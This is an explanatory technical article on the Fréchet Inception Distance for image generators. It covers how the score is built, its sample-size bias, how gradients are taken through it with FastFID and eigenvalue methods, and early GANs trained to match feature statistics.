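# Training Image Generators with Fréchet Inception Distance as the Loss

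## What does FID measure, and why use it as a training loss?

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is a score for image generators, neural networks that produce new pictures resembling those in a training collection. To compute it, researchers summarise a large set of generated images and a large set of real ones with a few statistics each, then measure the distance between the two summaries. A lower score is better, and zero means that the summaries are identical. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced the score in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) still called it the primary metric for ranking generative models in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*.

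For most of its history, people used FID only to evaluate generators trained with another loss (the number that training reduces). But the formula for FID is differentiable, so a computer can calculate which small changes to a generator's parameters would lower the score. Since 2020, a few researchers have used FID as the loss.

### How generators usually learn

An image generator takes a vector of random numbers, often with a label such as "goldfish" or a line of text, and outputs the pixels of a picture. Different random numbers give a different picture. Ideally the pictures are as realistic and varied as the training images, but it is hard to express this goal as a loss.

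Generative adversarial networks (GANs) get their loss from a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to tell real images from generated ones while the generator is trained to produce images it cannot tell apart from real ones. With an ideal discriminator, this training minimises a distance between the distributions of real and generated images, a result from the original 2014 GAN work that *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) recounts. In practice, the discriminator changes at every step, so a loss of 0.7 early in training means something different from a loss of 0.7 late in training, and the losses of two separately trained GANs are not comparable.

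Diffusion and flow-matching models train without a competing network. During training, the researcher mixes a real image with random noise, the network predicts either the clean image or the difference between the noise and the image (called the velocity), and the loss is the error in that prediction. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over many passes through the network, often 50 or more, whereas a one-step generator uses a single pass. The denoising loss is stable and easy to interpret, but it measures only how well the model denoises individual training images. Two models with similar denoising errors can still generate images of quite different quality, because errors accumulate over the passes.

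Researchers therefore need another number to compare a GAN with somebody else's diffusion model. Likelihood is the classical choice in statistics, but Heusel and colleagues point out that its value depends heavily on assumptions about noise in the data and that single samples can dominate it. Before FID, the score in common use was the Inception Score, which Tim Salimans and colleagues proposed in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016). It is high when an image classifier assigns each generated image confidently to one class and the whole set to many different classes. This calculation does not use real images, a gap that Heusel and colleagues set out to fill.

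### Building the score

FID takes four steps.

1. Pass every real image through Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet (a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes). Discard the class prediction and keep the 2048 activations of the last pooling layer, just before the classifier's output. These 2048 numbers are the image's features.
2. Average the features over the whole set to get a mean vector $\mu_r$, and compute their covariance matrix $\Sigma_r$. This is a table of 2048 by 2048 entries. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and every other entry holds the tendency of two features to rise and fall together.
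3. Do the same for the generated images, usually 50,000 of them, to get $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$.
4. Compute the Fréchet distance (FD):

$$\mathrm{FD} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The result is FID when the features come from Inception, but the same formula works with any other feature network. It gives the squared distance between two Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds of points, defined as the least average squared distance that the points of one cloud must move to form the other.

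The mean term, $\|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2$, grows as the average features of the generated images move away from those of the real images. For a single feature, the trace term reduces to $(\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$, the squared difference between the two standard deviations. If a feature averages 0.4 in both sets but has a standard deviation of 0.3 among real images and 0.1 among generated ones, the mean term is zero and the trace term is 0.04 because the generated images vary too little. If a generator always outputs the same picture, $\Sigma_g$ is zero and the score cannot fall below $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_r)$, however good that picture is.

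With many features, the trace term also depends on how the features vary together. *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance* (Mathiasen and Hvilshøj, 2020) gives an example in which one feature counts heads and another counts eyes. If generated images contain too few heads on average, the mean term is large, and the generator can lower it by producing more heads, whether or not each head belongs to a separate dog. The trace term uses the covariance of heads and eyes to compare how the two appear together in generated images and in real photographs.

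FID compares only the means and covariances of Inception features. Heusel and colleagues start from the fact that two distributions are identical when the averages of a sufficiently rich family of functions, such as polynomials of the data, agree. They replace the data with Inception features and, for practical reasons, use only polynomials of degree one and two, which give the mean and covariance. They model the features as Gaussian because, among all distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian requires the fewest further assumptions.

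Real Inception features are not Gaussian. They are never negative, and Bińkowski and colleagues found that typically about 2% of them are exactly zero. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj reply that it matters little whether the Gaussian assumption is true, because FID tracked image damage in experiments anyway. That seems a fair defence of using FID to evaluate generators that were not trained on it. It is a weaker defence of using FID as a loss, because two sets of images with the same feature means and covariances have an FID of zero even if they differ in every other respect.

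### The claim about human judgement

Heusel and colleagues wrote that FID rises as images are distorted more and is consistent with human judgement. As evidence, they computed reference statistics on all the photographs in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, then drew 50,000 of the photographs and damaged them in six ways at increasing strength: Gaussian noise, blur, black rectangles, a swirl effect, random black and white pixels, and the replacement of some faces with ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily with the damage in all six cases, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or moved in the wrong direction.

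This shows that FID gets the order right when the differences are large and the order would be obvious to a person. The experiment did not compare the curves with human ratings. It also did not include pairs of good generators with different kinds of flaws, which is the comparison researchers mostly use FID for. Bińkowski and colleagues repeated the distortion test and found that the Inception Score performed better than Heusel and colleagues had found, so the difference between the two scores may depend on details of the procedure.

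As early as 2018, *An Improved Evaluation Framework for Generative Adversarial Networks* gave counterexamples where FID contradicted human judgement, though it accepted that FID was far better than the Inception Score. In 2022, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues cited several studies in which FID correlated reasonably well with human judgements of fidelity, and five in which people and FID ranked models differently on datasets unlike ImageNet.

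### A property of a set, and of its size

FID is defined only for a set of images. In a set of 50,000, each image shifts the mean of the features by only 1/50,000 of its own deviation from that mean. FID also combines realism and variety into one number, so an FID of 5 does not show whether the images are slightly unrealistic or slightly too similar.

The FID estimate also depends on the number of images. Bińkowski and colleagues compared the training and test photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. Both sets come from the same source, so the true distance should be about zero, but with 10,000 images the estimate was about 8.1 and still falling as the number of images grew. They also proved that FID has no unbiased estimator, meaning that no formula applied to a finite sample gives the right answer on average for every pair of distributions.

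The mean term shows where the excess comes from. An average over $N$ generated images misses the generator's true average by a little, in a random direction. Squaring turns a random miss into a positive amount:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\mu_g - \mu_r\|^2 = \|\mu_g - \mu_r\|^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_g)}{N}$$

where $\hat\mu_g$ is the estimated mean. The excess shrinks as $1/N$, and it depends on $\Sigma_g$, that is, on the generator. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, derived the same pattern for the whole score: the expected FID at $N$ images is the true value plus $K/N$ plus much smaller terms, with a different $K$ for each generator.

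It follows that scores at different $N$ are not comparable, and that even a fixed $N$ does not guarantee a fair comparison. Chong and Forsyth trained two GANs of identical architecture independently of each other and plotted their FID against $1/N$. At one sample size the first GAN was better, at another they tied, and at a third the second GAN was better. Bińkowski and colleagues constructed a case with 2048 features in which 50,000 images reliably give the wrong order. Repeating the measurement does not expose the problem. Over 50 repetitions at 50,000 images, Chong and Forsyth's scores varied with a standard deviation of only about 0.04 to 0.06, on values between roughly 4 and 15, so the number looks far more trustworthy than it is. Their remedy is to compute FID at several sample sizes, fit a straight line against $1/N$ and read off the value where $1/N$ reaches zero. Most papers have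 kept to 50,000 images instead. (A training step handles far fewer images than that, which makes small samples the main practical obstacle to using FID as a loss.)

Heusel and colleagues computed $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ from the training set, but the precomputed statistics they published for five datasets came from training images in some cases and validation images (real photographs that the generator never trained on) in others. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj report that this caused some confusion, with papers quoting one kind of score or the other. They optimized FID against training images, so they reported it against validation images.

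Researchers conventionally compute FID on ImageNet against training-set statistics. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 50,000 real validation photographs score 1.68 this way. Many recent generators score around 1.5 or below, which is better than the real photographs, although people can still easily tell the generated images from real ones. Part of the explanation is that the generators learned from the same training set. A generator that only replayed training images would score close to zero, with only the sample-size excess left over. An FID below 1.68 therefore means that a generator's feature statistics are closer to the training set's than those of new real photographs are, but it doesn't mean that the generated images look more real.

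### The case for training on it, and the risk

Researchers have used FID to guide generator design from the start. In the 2017 paper, Heusel and colleagues looked for learning rates under which FID kept decreasing, and they ended training when the best models' FID no longer fell. Since then, researchers have kept the architectures, losses and settings that lower FID and dropped the rest. Yang and colleagues describe this as nearly a decade of indirect, collective "gradient descent" on one metric. If researchers are going to select for low FID anyway, they may as well train the generator's parameters to lower it directly.

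Yang and colleagues class diffusion, flow-matching and adversarial objectives as sample-level losses because each works on individual images, whereas the aim of generation concerns the whole distribution. GANs, for example, suffer from mode collapse, in which the generator repeatedly produces a few prototypes. An image-by-image loss can fail to penalize this if every prototype looks fine, but FID compares sets of images, and its trace term grows. Once $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ have been computed, training on FID also requires neither a discriminator nor further access to the real images.

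Using FID as a training loss risks running into Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. FID is a useful proxy for image quality because the two tend to improve together among generators trained in ordinary ways. Optimizing FID directly can produce generators that score better without making better images. Choosing the best of twenty models by FID optimizes it only weakly, whereas training on it adjusts every parameter at every step to lower it.

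*A Note on the Inception Score* (2018) had already shown the risk of optimizing a metric directly. It describes slightly altering the output of an existing GAN until the images scored 900 out of a possible 1,000, when the best published models scored around 10. The altered images looked no more natural than the originals. The paper also argues that choosing models by their Inception Score has the same effect on a field, but much more slowly.

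FID should be harder to fool, since the generated set has to match 2048 means and about two million distinct variances and covariances computed from real photographs. But all of these statistics describe the features of one classifier, and Kynkäänniemi and colleagues observe that a network trained to sort images into ImageNet classes can ignore anything that does not help with that task.

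## How is a gradient taken through FID?

FID is differentiable, so deep learning software can in principle compute its gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each of the generator's weights increases. An optimizer then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the score. Computing the gradient is difficult because the FID formula contains the square root of a matrix with four million entries, and the software must recompute that square root at every training step.

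### From the score back to the weights

Let $y_i = G_\theta(z_i)$ be the image that the generator, with weights $\theta$, makes from the random vector $z_i$, and let $x_i = \phi(y_i)$ be its Inception features. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in neural networks, works backwards from the score to the features, then to the pixels, and then to the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{FD} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} J_G(z_i)^\top J_\phi(y_i)^\top g_i, \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{FD}}{\partial x_i}$$

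Here $g_i$ holds 2048 numbers, the rates at which FD changes with each feature of image $i$. The matrix $J_\phi(y_i)$ holds the rate at which each feature changes with each pixel value, and $J_G(z_i)$ holds the rate at which each pixel value changes with each weight. These matrices would be enormous, so the software never writes them out and instead multiplies $g_i$ by them one network layer at a time.

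For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, the 2048 numbers in $g_i$ become 196,608 numbers after the pass back through Inception, one for each red, green and blue value. After the pass back through the generator they become one number per weight, and the software adds these up over the images. Inception's own weights stay fixed, and the real images enter only through $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$, which are constants. (Stopping at the pixels gives a way to alter an image so that FID moves, with no generator involved.)

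The reverse pass needs the intermediate results of both networks for every image, so memory limits the batch size. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj (2020), in *Fast Fréchet Inception Distance*, found that SAGAN, a GAN with attention layers, filled the 11 GB of memory on their graphics card at a batch size of 64. To reach 128, they had to recompute some intermediate results and store numbers in 16 bits.

### The gradient for one image

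The only part specific to FID is $g_i$, which a short calculation gives exactly. Suppose one of the $N$ feature vectors, $x$, moves by a small amount $\delta$ while the others stay fixed. Let $\Sigma_g$ be the covariance computed by dividing by $N$, the number of images.

If one generated image's feature vector moves by $\delta$, the mean $\mu_g$ over all $N$ generated images moves by $\delta/N$. The gradient of the mean term $\|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2$ with respect to that feature vector is therefore $\frac{2}{N}(\mu_g - \mu_r)$, which is the same for every image.

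The covariance changes, to first order, by

$$d\Sigma_g = \frac{1}{N}\left[\delta\,(x-\mu_g)^\top + (x-\mu_g)\,\delta^\top\right]$$

The shift in the mean adds nothing here because the deviations from the mean sum to zero. In the trace term, $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_g)$ has the derivative $I$ (the identity matrix) with respect to $\Sigma_g$, and $-2\,\mathrm{Tr}\big((\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$ has the derivative $-A$, where

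$$A = \Sigma_g^{-1/2}\left(\Sigma_g^{1/2}\,\Sigma_r\,\Sigma_g^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\Sigma_g^{-1/2}$$

This follows from the matrix version of a familiar rule. The derivative of $\sqrt{s}$ is $1/(2\sqrt{s})$, and the change in $\mathrm{Tr}(S^{1/2})$ is $\frac12\mathrm{Tr}(S^{-1/2}\,dS)$. Combining $I - A$ with $d\Sigma_g$ gives the gradient of the trace term, $\frac{2}{N}(I-A)(x-\mu_g)$. Adding the two gradients gives

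$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{FD}}{\partial x} = \frac{2}{N}\,\big(x - T(x)\big), \qquad T(x) = \mu_r + A\,(x - \mu_g)$$

The map $T$ subtracts the generated mean, multiplies the result by $A$, and adds the real mean. This turns the Gaussian fitted to the generated features into the one fitted to the real features. *On the Bures-Wasserstein distance between positive definite matrices* (2017) gives the identity $A\Sigma_g A = \Sigma_r$ (in FID's notation), so the transported features have the same covariance as the real ones. Other maps also match the covariance, but *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) proves that $T$ moves the points by the least average squared distance.

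FD is defined as that least average squared distance, so it equals the average of $\|x_i - T(x_i)\|^2$ over the generated images. Its gradient equals the gradient of this average with each $T(x_i)$ held fixed as a target. Training on FD therefore amounts to regression in feature space, where each generated image has its own target and the targets change after every update.

The features cannot move freely because all the images share one set of generator weights. If they could, a single gradient step of size $N/2$ would move each one to its target and bring FD to zero. A target also may not correspond to any possible image, because Inception features are never negative but the formula for $T$ allows negative entries.

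### A worked example with one feature

Suppose the features are single numbers. The real ones have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the generated ones have mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Then

$$\mathrm{FD} = (0-1)^2 + (2-1)^2 = 2$$

With one feature, $A$ is the ratio of the standard deviations, $\sigma_r/\sigma_g = 2$, so $T(x) = 2(x-1)$. Three generated samples at 0, 1 and 2 get these gradients:

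| Sample $x$ | Target $T(x)$ | Mean term | Trace term | Total gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | $2/N$ | $2/N$ | $4/N$ |
| 1 | 0 | $2/N$ | 0 | $2/N$ |
| 2 | 2 | $2/N$ | $-2/N$ | 0 |

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the samples at 0 and 1 move down and the sample at 2 stays where it is. The generated mean is too high, but the generated samples are also too close together. Lowering the sample at 2 would improve the mean and reduce the spread, and the two effects cancel. The map gives the same result. It sends the point one standard deviation above the generated mean to the point one standard deviation above the real mean, and both points are 2, so the sample is already at its target.

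The smallest population with these statistics, two samples at 0 and 2, is easy to check by hand. Moving the upper sample from 2 to $2+\varepsilon$ raises both the mean and the standard deviation by $\varepsilon/2$, and FD becomes $(1+\varepsilon/2)^2 + (1-\varepsilon/2)^2 = 2 + \varepsilon^2/2$. This has no linear term in $\varepsilon$, so the gradient for the upper sample is zero. Moving the lower sample from 0 to $\varepsilon$ raises the mean by $\varepsilon/2$ and lowers the standard deviation by the same amount. FD becomes $2(1+\varepsilon/2)^2$, which has slope 2 at $\varepsilon = 0$, matching $4/N$ for $N=2$.

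The gradient for an image thus depends on where its features lie relative to the whole generated set, not directly on whether the image looks right. Once the generated mean and covariance match the real ones, $A$ is the identity, $T(x) = x$, and every image gets a gradient of zero, even if it looks wrong.

Software usually divides the covariance by $N-1$ instead of $N$. This multiplies the trace term's part of the gradient by $N/(N-1)$, a change of under 1% at 128 images.

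### Why the matrix square root was the obstacle

The formula for $T$ contains matrix square roots, and so does FD itself. The original FID code computes $(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}$ explicitly with a routine from the Python library SciPy. The routine first computes a Schur decomposition, which factors the 2048 by 2048 product as $QVQ^\top$, where $Q$ is a rotation and $V$ is triangular (all zeros below the diagonal). It then finds a triangular matrix $U$ with $U^2 = V$, starting with the square roots of the diagonal entries and filling in one diagonal at a time. The root is $QUQ^\top$, and the sum of its diagonal goes into FID.

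A matrix usually has many square roots, because each diagonal entry of $U$ can be positive or negative. FID needs the square root for which all the diagonal entries of $U$ are positive, which is the one SciPy returns.

Every stage of this routine takes time proportional to $d^3$, where $d$ is the number of features, according to Hvilshøj's (2021) lecture slides *Fast Fréchet Inception Distance*, which have the same title as the paper. The other terms take time proportional to $d$ once the means and covariances are known. On Mathiasen and Hvilshøj's workstation, the square root took about 10 seconds.

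Computing FID's matrix square root takes about 10 seconds, which hardly matters when evaluating a finished model but is too slow for a training step. With 10,000 generated images, Mathiasen and Hvilshøj spent about 10 seconds on the Inception features and another 10 on the root. At 128 images, the time for the features falls to about 0.1 seconds, but the root still takes 10 because the matrix is still 2048 by 2048. One update of DCGAN, a small early GAN, took 0.09 seconds on the same machine, so a naive FID loss would have made each update more than a hundred times slower. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj suspect that this is why nobody had used FID as a loss before.

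### FastFID

FID only needs the trace of the root, a single number, and FastFID gets the trace without building the root. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its eigenvalues, the factors by which the matrix stretches the directions it leaves unchanged. The eigenvalues of the positive root are the square roots of the original eigenvalues, so

$$\mathrm{Tr}\left((\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right) = \sum_i \sqrt{\lambda_i(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)}$$

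This does not save much by itself, since finding the eigenvalues of a $d$ by $d$ matrix also takes time proportional to $d^3$. The saving comes from the small number of generated images. Let $m$ be the batch size, and put the $m$ feature vectors side by side in a matrix $X$ with $d$ rows and $m$ columns. Subtract the mean from every column and divide by $\sqrt{m-1}$ to get $C$. Then

$$\Sigma_g = CC^\top$$

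With 128 images, all four million entries of $\Sigma_g$ come from the 262,144 entries of $C$.

The next step uses the standard fact that $PR$ and $RP$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues whenever both products are defined. If $PRv = \lambda v$ with $\lambda \neq 0$, multiplying both sides by $R$ gives $RP(Rv) = \lambda (Rv)$. The vector $Rv$ cannot be zero, since otherwise $\lambda v$ would be zero, so $\lambda$ is also an eigenvalue of $RP$.

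Take $P = \Sigma_r C$ and $R = C^\top$. Then $PR$ is $\Sigma_r\Sigma_g$, with 2048 rows and columns, and $RP$ is

$$M = C^\top \Sigma_r\, C$$

which has only $m$ rows and columns. FastFID computes the eigenvalues of $M$ and adds up their square roots.

With two images, the trace can be computed by hand. Let $q = (x_1-x_2)^\top\Sigma_r(x_1-x_2)$. Then $M$ is a 2 by 2 matrix with $q/4$ on the diagonal and $-q/4$ off it, and its eigenvalues are 0 and $q/2$. The trace of the square root of the 2048 by 2048 matrix is therefore $\sqrt{q/2}$. One eigenvalue of $M$ is always zero because the columns of $C$ sum to zero, so for a batch of $m$ images the trace is a sum of at most $m-1$ nonzero terms.

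A training step with FastFID then goes as follows.

1. Generate $m$ images, pass them through Inception, and compute $\mu_g$ and $C$. The real statistics $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are already stored.
2. Form $M = C^\top\Sigma_r C$, find its eigenvalues and add their square roots.
3. Compute $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_g)$ as the sum of the squared entries of $C$, and put the terms together.
4. Backpropagate through all of this to the generator's weights.

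Step 4 needs the derivative of an eigenvalue. Because $M$ is symmetric, a small change $dM$ changes a non-repeated eigenvalue with unit eigenvector $v$ by $v^\top dM\, v$. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj used PyTorch, whose stable release at the time could differentiate its eigenvalue routine for symmetric matrices but not its general one. The result agrees with the formula for one image. Differentiating gives $AC = \Sigma_r C M^{-1/2}$, where the inverse root is taken over the nonzero eigenvalues. The columns of $AC$ are the stretched deviations in $T$, so FastFID finds every image's target without computing $A$ itself.

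### How much time it saves

Forming $M$ takes $O(d^2m)$ time and finding its eigenvalues takes $O(m^3)$, compared with $O(d^3)$ for computing the explicit root. For 2048 features and 128 images, this is about 0.54 billion operations instead of 8.6 billion, a factor of 16.

At a batch size of 128, Mathiasen and Hvilshøj timed FID at 12.15 seconds with the older method and 0.23 seconds with FastFID, which is about 53 times faster. Hvilshøj reports speed-ups for the whole FID computation ranging from 497 times at 8 images to 29 times at 256. For the trace alone, the speed-ups range from 7,574 to 497 times. With the trace this fast, FastFID spends most of its running time on the Inception features.

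Judging by the operation count, FastFID should compute the trace only about 8 times faster at 256 images, which explains little of the factor of 497. The rest probably arises because SciPy's routine is a poor match for modern hardware, while FastFID spends most of its operations on plain matrix multiplication, which runs very fast. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj note that an existing implementation in TensorFlow, Google's deep learning library, already computed the trace from eigenvalues. It did not use the small batch, so it still took time proportional to $d^3$, but it had a better constant factor than SciPy's routine. They estimate that FastFID saves about 130 days of computation in one training example compared with SciPy, and about 13 days compared with the TensorFlow implementation. A fair baseline would thus take closer to a second or so per step than twelve. That is still several times slower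 than FastFID, but fast enough that other researchers could probably have trained on FID earlier had they wanted to.

FastFID is also more accurate, at least on the test they ran. They made the real and generated covariances equal, so that the correct trace was known exactly, and used 32-bit numbers to amplify rounding errors:

| Images $m$ | Correct trace | Error of SciPy's root | Error of FastFID |
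|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 62,955.6 | 300.0 | 0.0000 |
| 64 | 128,947.6 | 408.3 | 0.0078 |
| 128 | 259,586.1 | 565.4 | 0.0156 |
| 256 | 523,360.3 | 785.0 | 0.0312 |

SciPy's errors are between 0.15% and 0.5% of the trace. FID subtracts twice this trace from $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_r) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_g)$, and for a good generator the terms nearly cancel, so even a small relative error in the trace can be large compared with the difference. The test somewhat favours FastFID because all four sample sizes are far below 2048, so the explicit method has to take the square root of a matrix whose eigenvalues are mostly zero.

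### Fewer images than features

A covariance matrix estimated from $m$ images has at most $m-1$ nonzero eigenvalues, so a batch of 128 gives at most 127 out of 2048. Heusel and colleagues warned users of their code to supply more than 2048 images, because otherwise the matrix square root can produce complex numbers or fail. FastFID doesn't have this problem, and it gets faster as $m$ shrinks.

But FID computed on such a small batch is a poor estimate of the true FID. The real photographs vary along the 1,921 or more directions in which the batch has no variation, and the trace term adds all of that variance to the score. A batch of 128 therefore cannot score below the sum of the 1,921 smallest eigenvalues of $\Sigma_r$. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj tracked a DCGAN on celebrity faces and fitted a line in which FID at 10,000 images was about 1.086 times FID at 128 images, minus 54. A small-batch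 score of 60 corresponded to a score of about 11.

The correlation was 0.995, so the small batch tracked a single model's improvement well. If the excess were constant, it would also do no harm in training, because its gradient would be zero. But Chong and Forsyth showed that the excess differs between generators, so a generator can lower its small-batch FID by reducing the excess. The DCGAN run doesn't rule this out, because a straight line can fit a long fall in FID closely and still be misleading about small changes near the end.

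With only two images, the covariance has a single nonzero eigenvalue, so the map $T$ cannot carry it onto $\Sigma_r$. The pair with the lowest possible FID lies on either side of the real mean, along the direction in which real photographs vary most. Two randomly chosen real photographs would have a higher FID than this artificial pair. Larger batches have a milder version of the same problem. A perfect generator would still get a nonzero gradient from each small batch, and these gradients need not average to zero.

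Accumulating gradients over small batches, the usual remedy for limited memory, does not work for FID. An ordinary loss is an average over images, so ten batches of 100 images give the same gradient as one batch of 1,000. With FID, each batch of 100 would have its own mean, covariance and poorly estimated map $T$, so averaging the ten gradients would not give the same result as using a single map estimated from all 1,000 images.

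Estimating $T$ takes many images, but once $T$ is known, the gradient for an image depends only on that image's features. One can therefore estimate $T$ from a large population of images and backpropagate through a small batch. Yang and colleagues do this, having found that training on FD computed from single batches made a generator worse.

### Taking the trace with a large population

FastFID's shortcut stops helping when the population reaches tens of thousands. For example, a population of 50,000 would give the matrix $M$ 50,000 rows and columns, compared with 2048 in the original problem. At that size, it makes more sense to use $d$ by $d$ matrices again and avoid SciPy's slow routine.

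Yang and colleagues compute $\Sigma_r^{1/2}$ once, before training, since the real statistics never change. At each step they form

$$\Sigma_r^{1/2}\,\Sigma_g\,\Sigma_r^{1/2}$$

and add up the square roots of its eigenvalues. The fact about $PR$ and $RP$ justifies this too, now with $P = \Sigma_r^{1/2}$ and $R = \Sigma_r^{1/2}\Sigma_g$. The gain is that $\Sigma_r\Sigma_g$ is generally not symmetric, while the new matrix is. Symmetric matrices have real eigenvalues, and there are faster routines for them. Yang and colleagues tried PyTorch's general eigenvalue routine and its symmetric one and found that they performed about equally well, but the symmetric one was significantly faster.

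The same matrix appears in an equivalent formula for the transport map that *Dense associative memory for Gaussian distributions* (2025) uses:

$$A = \Sigma_r^{1/2}\left(\Sigma_r^{1/2}\,\Sigma_g\,\Sigma_r^{1/2}\right)^{-1/2}\Sigma_r^{1/2}$$

So the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of one symmetric matrix give both the loss and its gradient.

Each step again takes $O(d^3)$ time for each feature network in the loss, whatever the population size. Besides Inception, Yang and colleagues use networks with 1024 to 1152 features, which take much less computation because halving $d$ cuts the eigenvalue work to about an eighth. As an alternative to eigenvalues, *Entropic Optimal Transport between Unbalanced Gaussian Measures has a Closed Form* (2020) describes computing the covariance part of the distance and its gradient with Newton–Schulz iterations, which approximate a matrix square root by repeated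 matrix multiplication and so run efficiently on graphics cards.

### Learning the statistics instead

All of these methods store a covariance matrix with $d^2$ entries. That is fine for 2048 features, but for the raw pixels of a 256 by 256 colour image, the matrix would have about 39 billion entries. *Amortized Moment Matching for Visual Generation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids storing this matrix by training small neural networks, called amortizers, to stand in for the means and covariances.

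Their method uses a link between covariance and denoising. Mix a feature $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $z = tx + (1-t)\epsilon$, where $t$ is between 0 and 1, and look for the best straight-line prediction of $x - \epsilon$ from $z$. For a single feature with variance $\sigma^2$, the slope of that line is

$$\frac{t\sigma^2 - (1-t)}{t^2\sigma^2 + (1-t)^2}$$

The slope rises with $\sigma^2$, so it determines the variance. In the worked example with $t = 1/2$, the slope is 0 for the generated feature (standard deviation 1) and 1.2 for the real one (standard deviation 2). With many features, the slope becomes a matrix, and Liu and colleagues prove that this matrix determines the covariance exactly.

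Training alternates between two updates. The first trains the amortizers to denoise real and generated features with such linear predictions. The second keeps the amortizers fixed and updates the generator, moving its features to reduce the difference between the two sets of means and slopes. The method only needs the product of the slope matrix with one feature vector at a time, not the full matrix, and a neural network can supply that product with an amount of computation that does not grow with $d^2$.

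The resulting gradient is not exactly that of FD. Liu and colleagues scale the covariance part so that it roughly matches FD's gradient when the covariance is close to the identity matrix, but the match is looser away from that point. The amortizers also make estimation errors. On real Inception features, the mean squared error of the covariance estimate was 0.000114 for all images together and about 19 times as large for separate ImageNet classes, where the amortizer had far fewer photographs of each class to learn from.

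## What happened when GANs were first trained on FID?

Researchers trained generators to match the statistics of image features before anyone trained one on FID. In 2016, Salimans and colleagues kept the usual discriminator but trained the generator to reproduce the average features that the discriminator computed for real images. Three papers between 2017 and 2020 extended the idea from averages to variances and covariances. Their losses closely resemble FID, but none uses the Inception network, and only one uses the Fréchet formula.

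### Matching feature statistics before FID

*McGan* (Mroueh, Sercu and Goel, 2017) trained a feature network against the generator. Training alternates between adjusting the feature network to move the statistics of real and generated images as far apart as possible and adjusting the generator to bring them together. The loss is the distance between the two mean vectors when comparing means, and the sum of the $k$ largest singular values of the difference between the two matrices when comparing covariances (for a symmetric matrix, these are the absolute values of its eigenvalues). Training estimates this sum from $k$ pairs of directions, 16 in the main experiments, without building either matrix.

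On CIFAR-10, a generator trained with labels to match covariances reached an Inception Score of 7.29, while a Wasserstein GAN with the same architecture scored 3.24. Mroueh and colleagues show that the Wasserstein GAN is a special case that matches only means. Without labels, covariance matching scored 6.73 and the Wasserstein GAN 6.39, so much of the gap with labels came from the Wasserstein GAN failing to train properly in that setting.

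Training a generator against a discriminator is hard to keep stable. In *Learning Implicit Generative Models by Matching Perceptual Features*, dos Santos, Mroueh and colleagues (2019) trained generators without a discriminator. They used two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, VGG19 and ResNet18, and kept them fixed. They took features from all the convolutional layers, about 850,000 numbers per image in the largest version. A covariance matrix for that many features would have over 700 billion entries, so they matched only the mean and variance of each feature. They computed the statistics of the real images once, before training.

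Statistics computed from only 64 generated images per step were noisy. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the real and generated means, the gradient of $\|\Delta\|^2$ is $2\Delta$ times the gradient of $\Delta$. Dos Santos and colleagues replaced the factor $\Delta$ with a running average over many steps and took gradients only through the current batch. With a plain running average, almost all the generated faces were badly distorted at batch sizes below 512. When they updated the average with Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts its step sizes, 64 images were enough.

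The best generator reached an FID of 13.5 on CIFAR-10 at 50,000 images, where real images score 3.2. At 5,000 images it scored 18.1, against 25.5 for SNGAN, a GAN whose discriminator is constrained so that its output cannot change too sharply. The choice of features made a large difference. Features from a VGG19 classifier gave an FID of 20.8, while features from an autoencoder (a network trained to compress and reconstruct images) with the same architecture, number of features and training images gave 57.2. Using one layer of the classifier instead of all 16 gave 114.8.

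*Image Generation Via Minimizing Fréchet Distance in Discriminator Feature Space* (Doan, Manchanda et al., 2020) came closest to FID. Its discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones in the ordinary way, but the generator's loss is the Fréchet distance between the discriminator's internal features for a batch of real images and for a batch of generated ones. Because the discriminator changes throughout training, the feature statistics of the real images change too, so the method has to re-estimate them from each batch.

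They also borrowed average pooling from FID, using it in place of the last convolutional layer because averaging many activations should make the features closer to Gaussian. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation, worked significantly better, and they could only conjecture why. The resulting Fréchet-GAN had the lowest FID of the six methods they compared on handwritten digits, celebrity faces and bedrooms. On bedrooms it scored 16.34, while the next best method scored 26.97. On CIFAR-10 it came second with 24.64, behind a method that scored 23.56.

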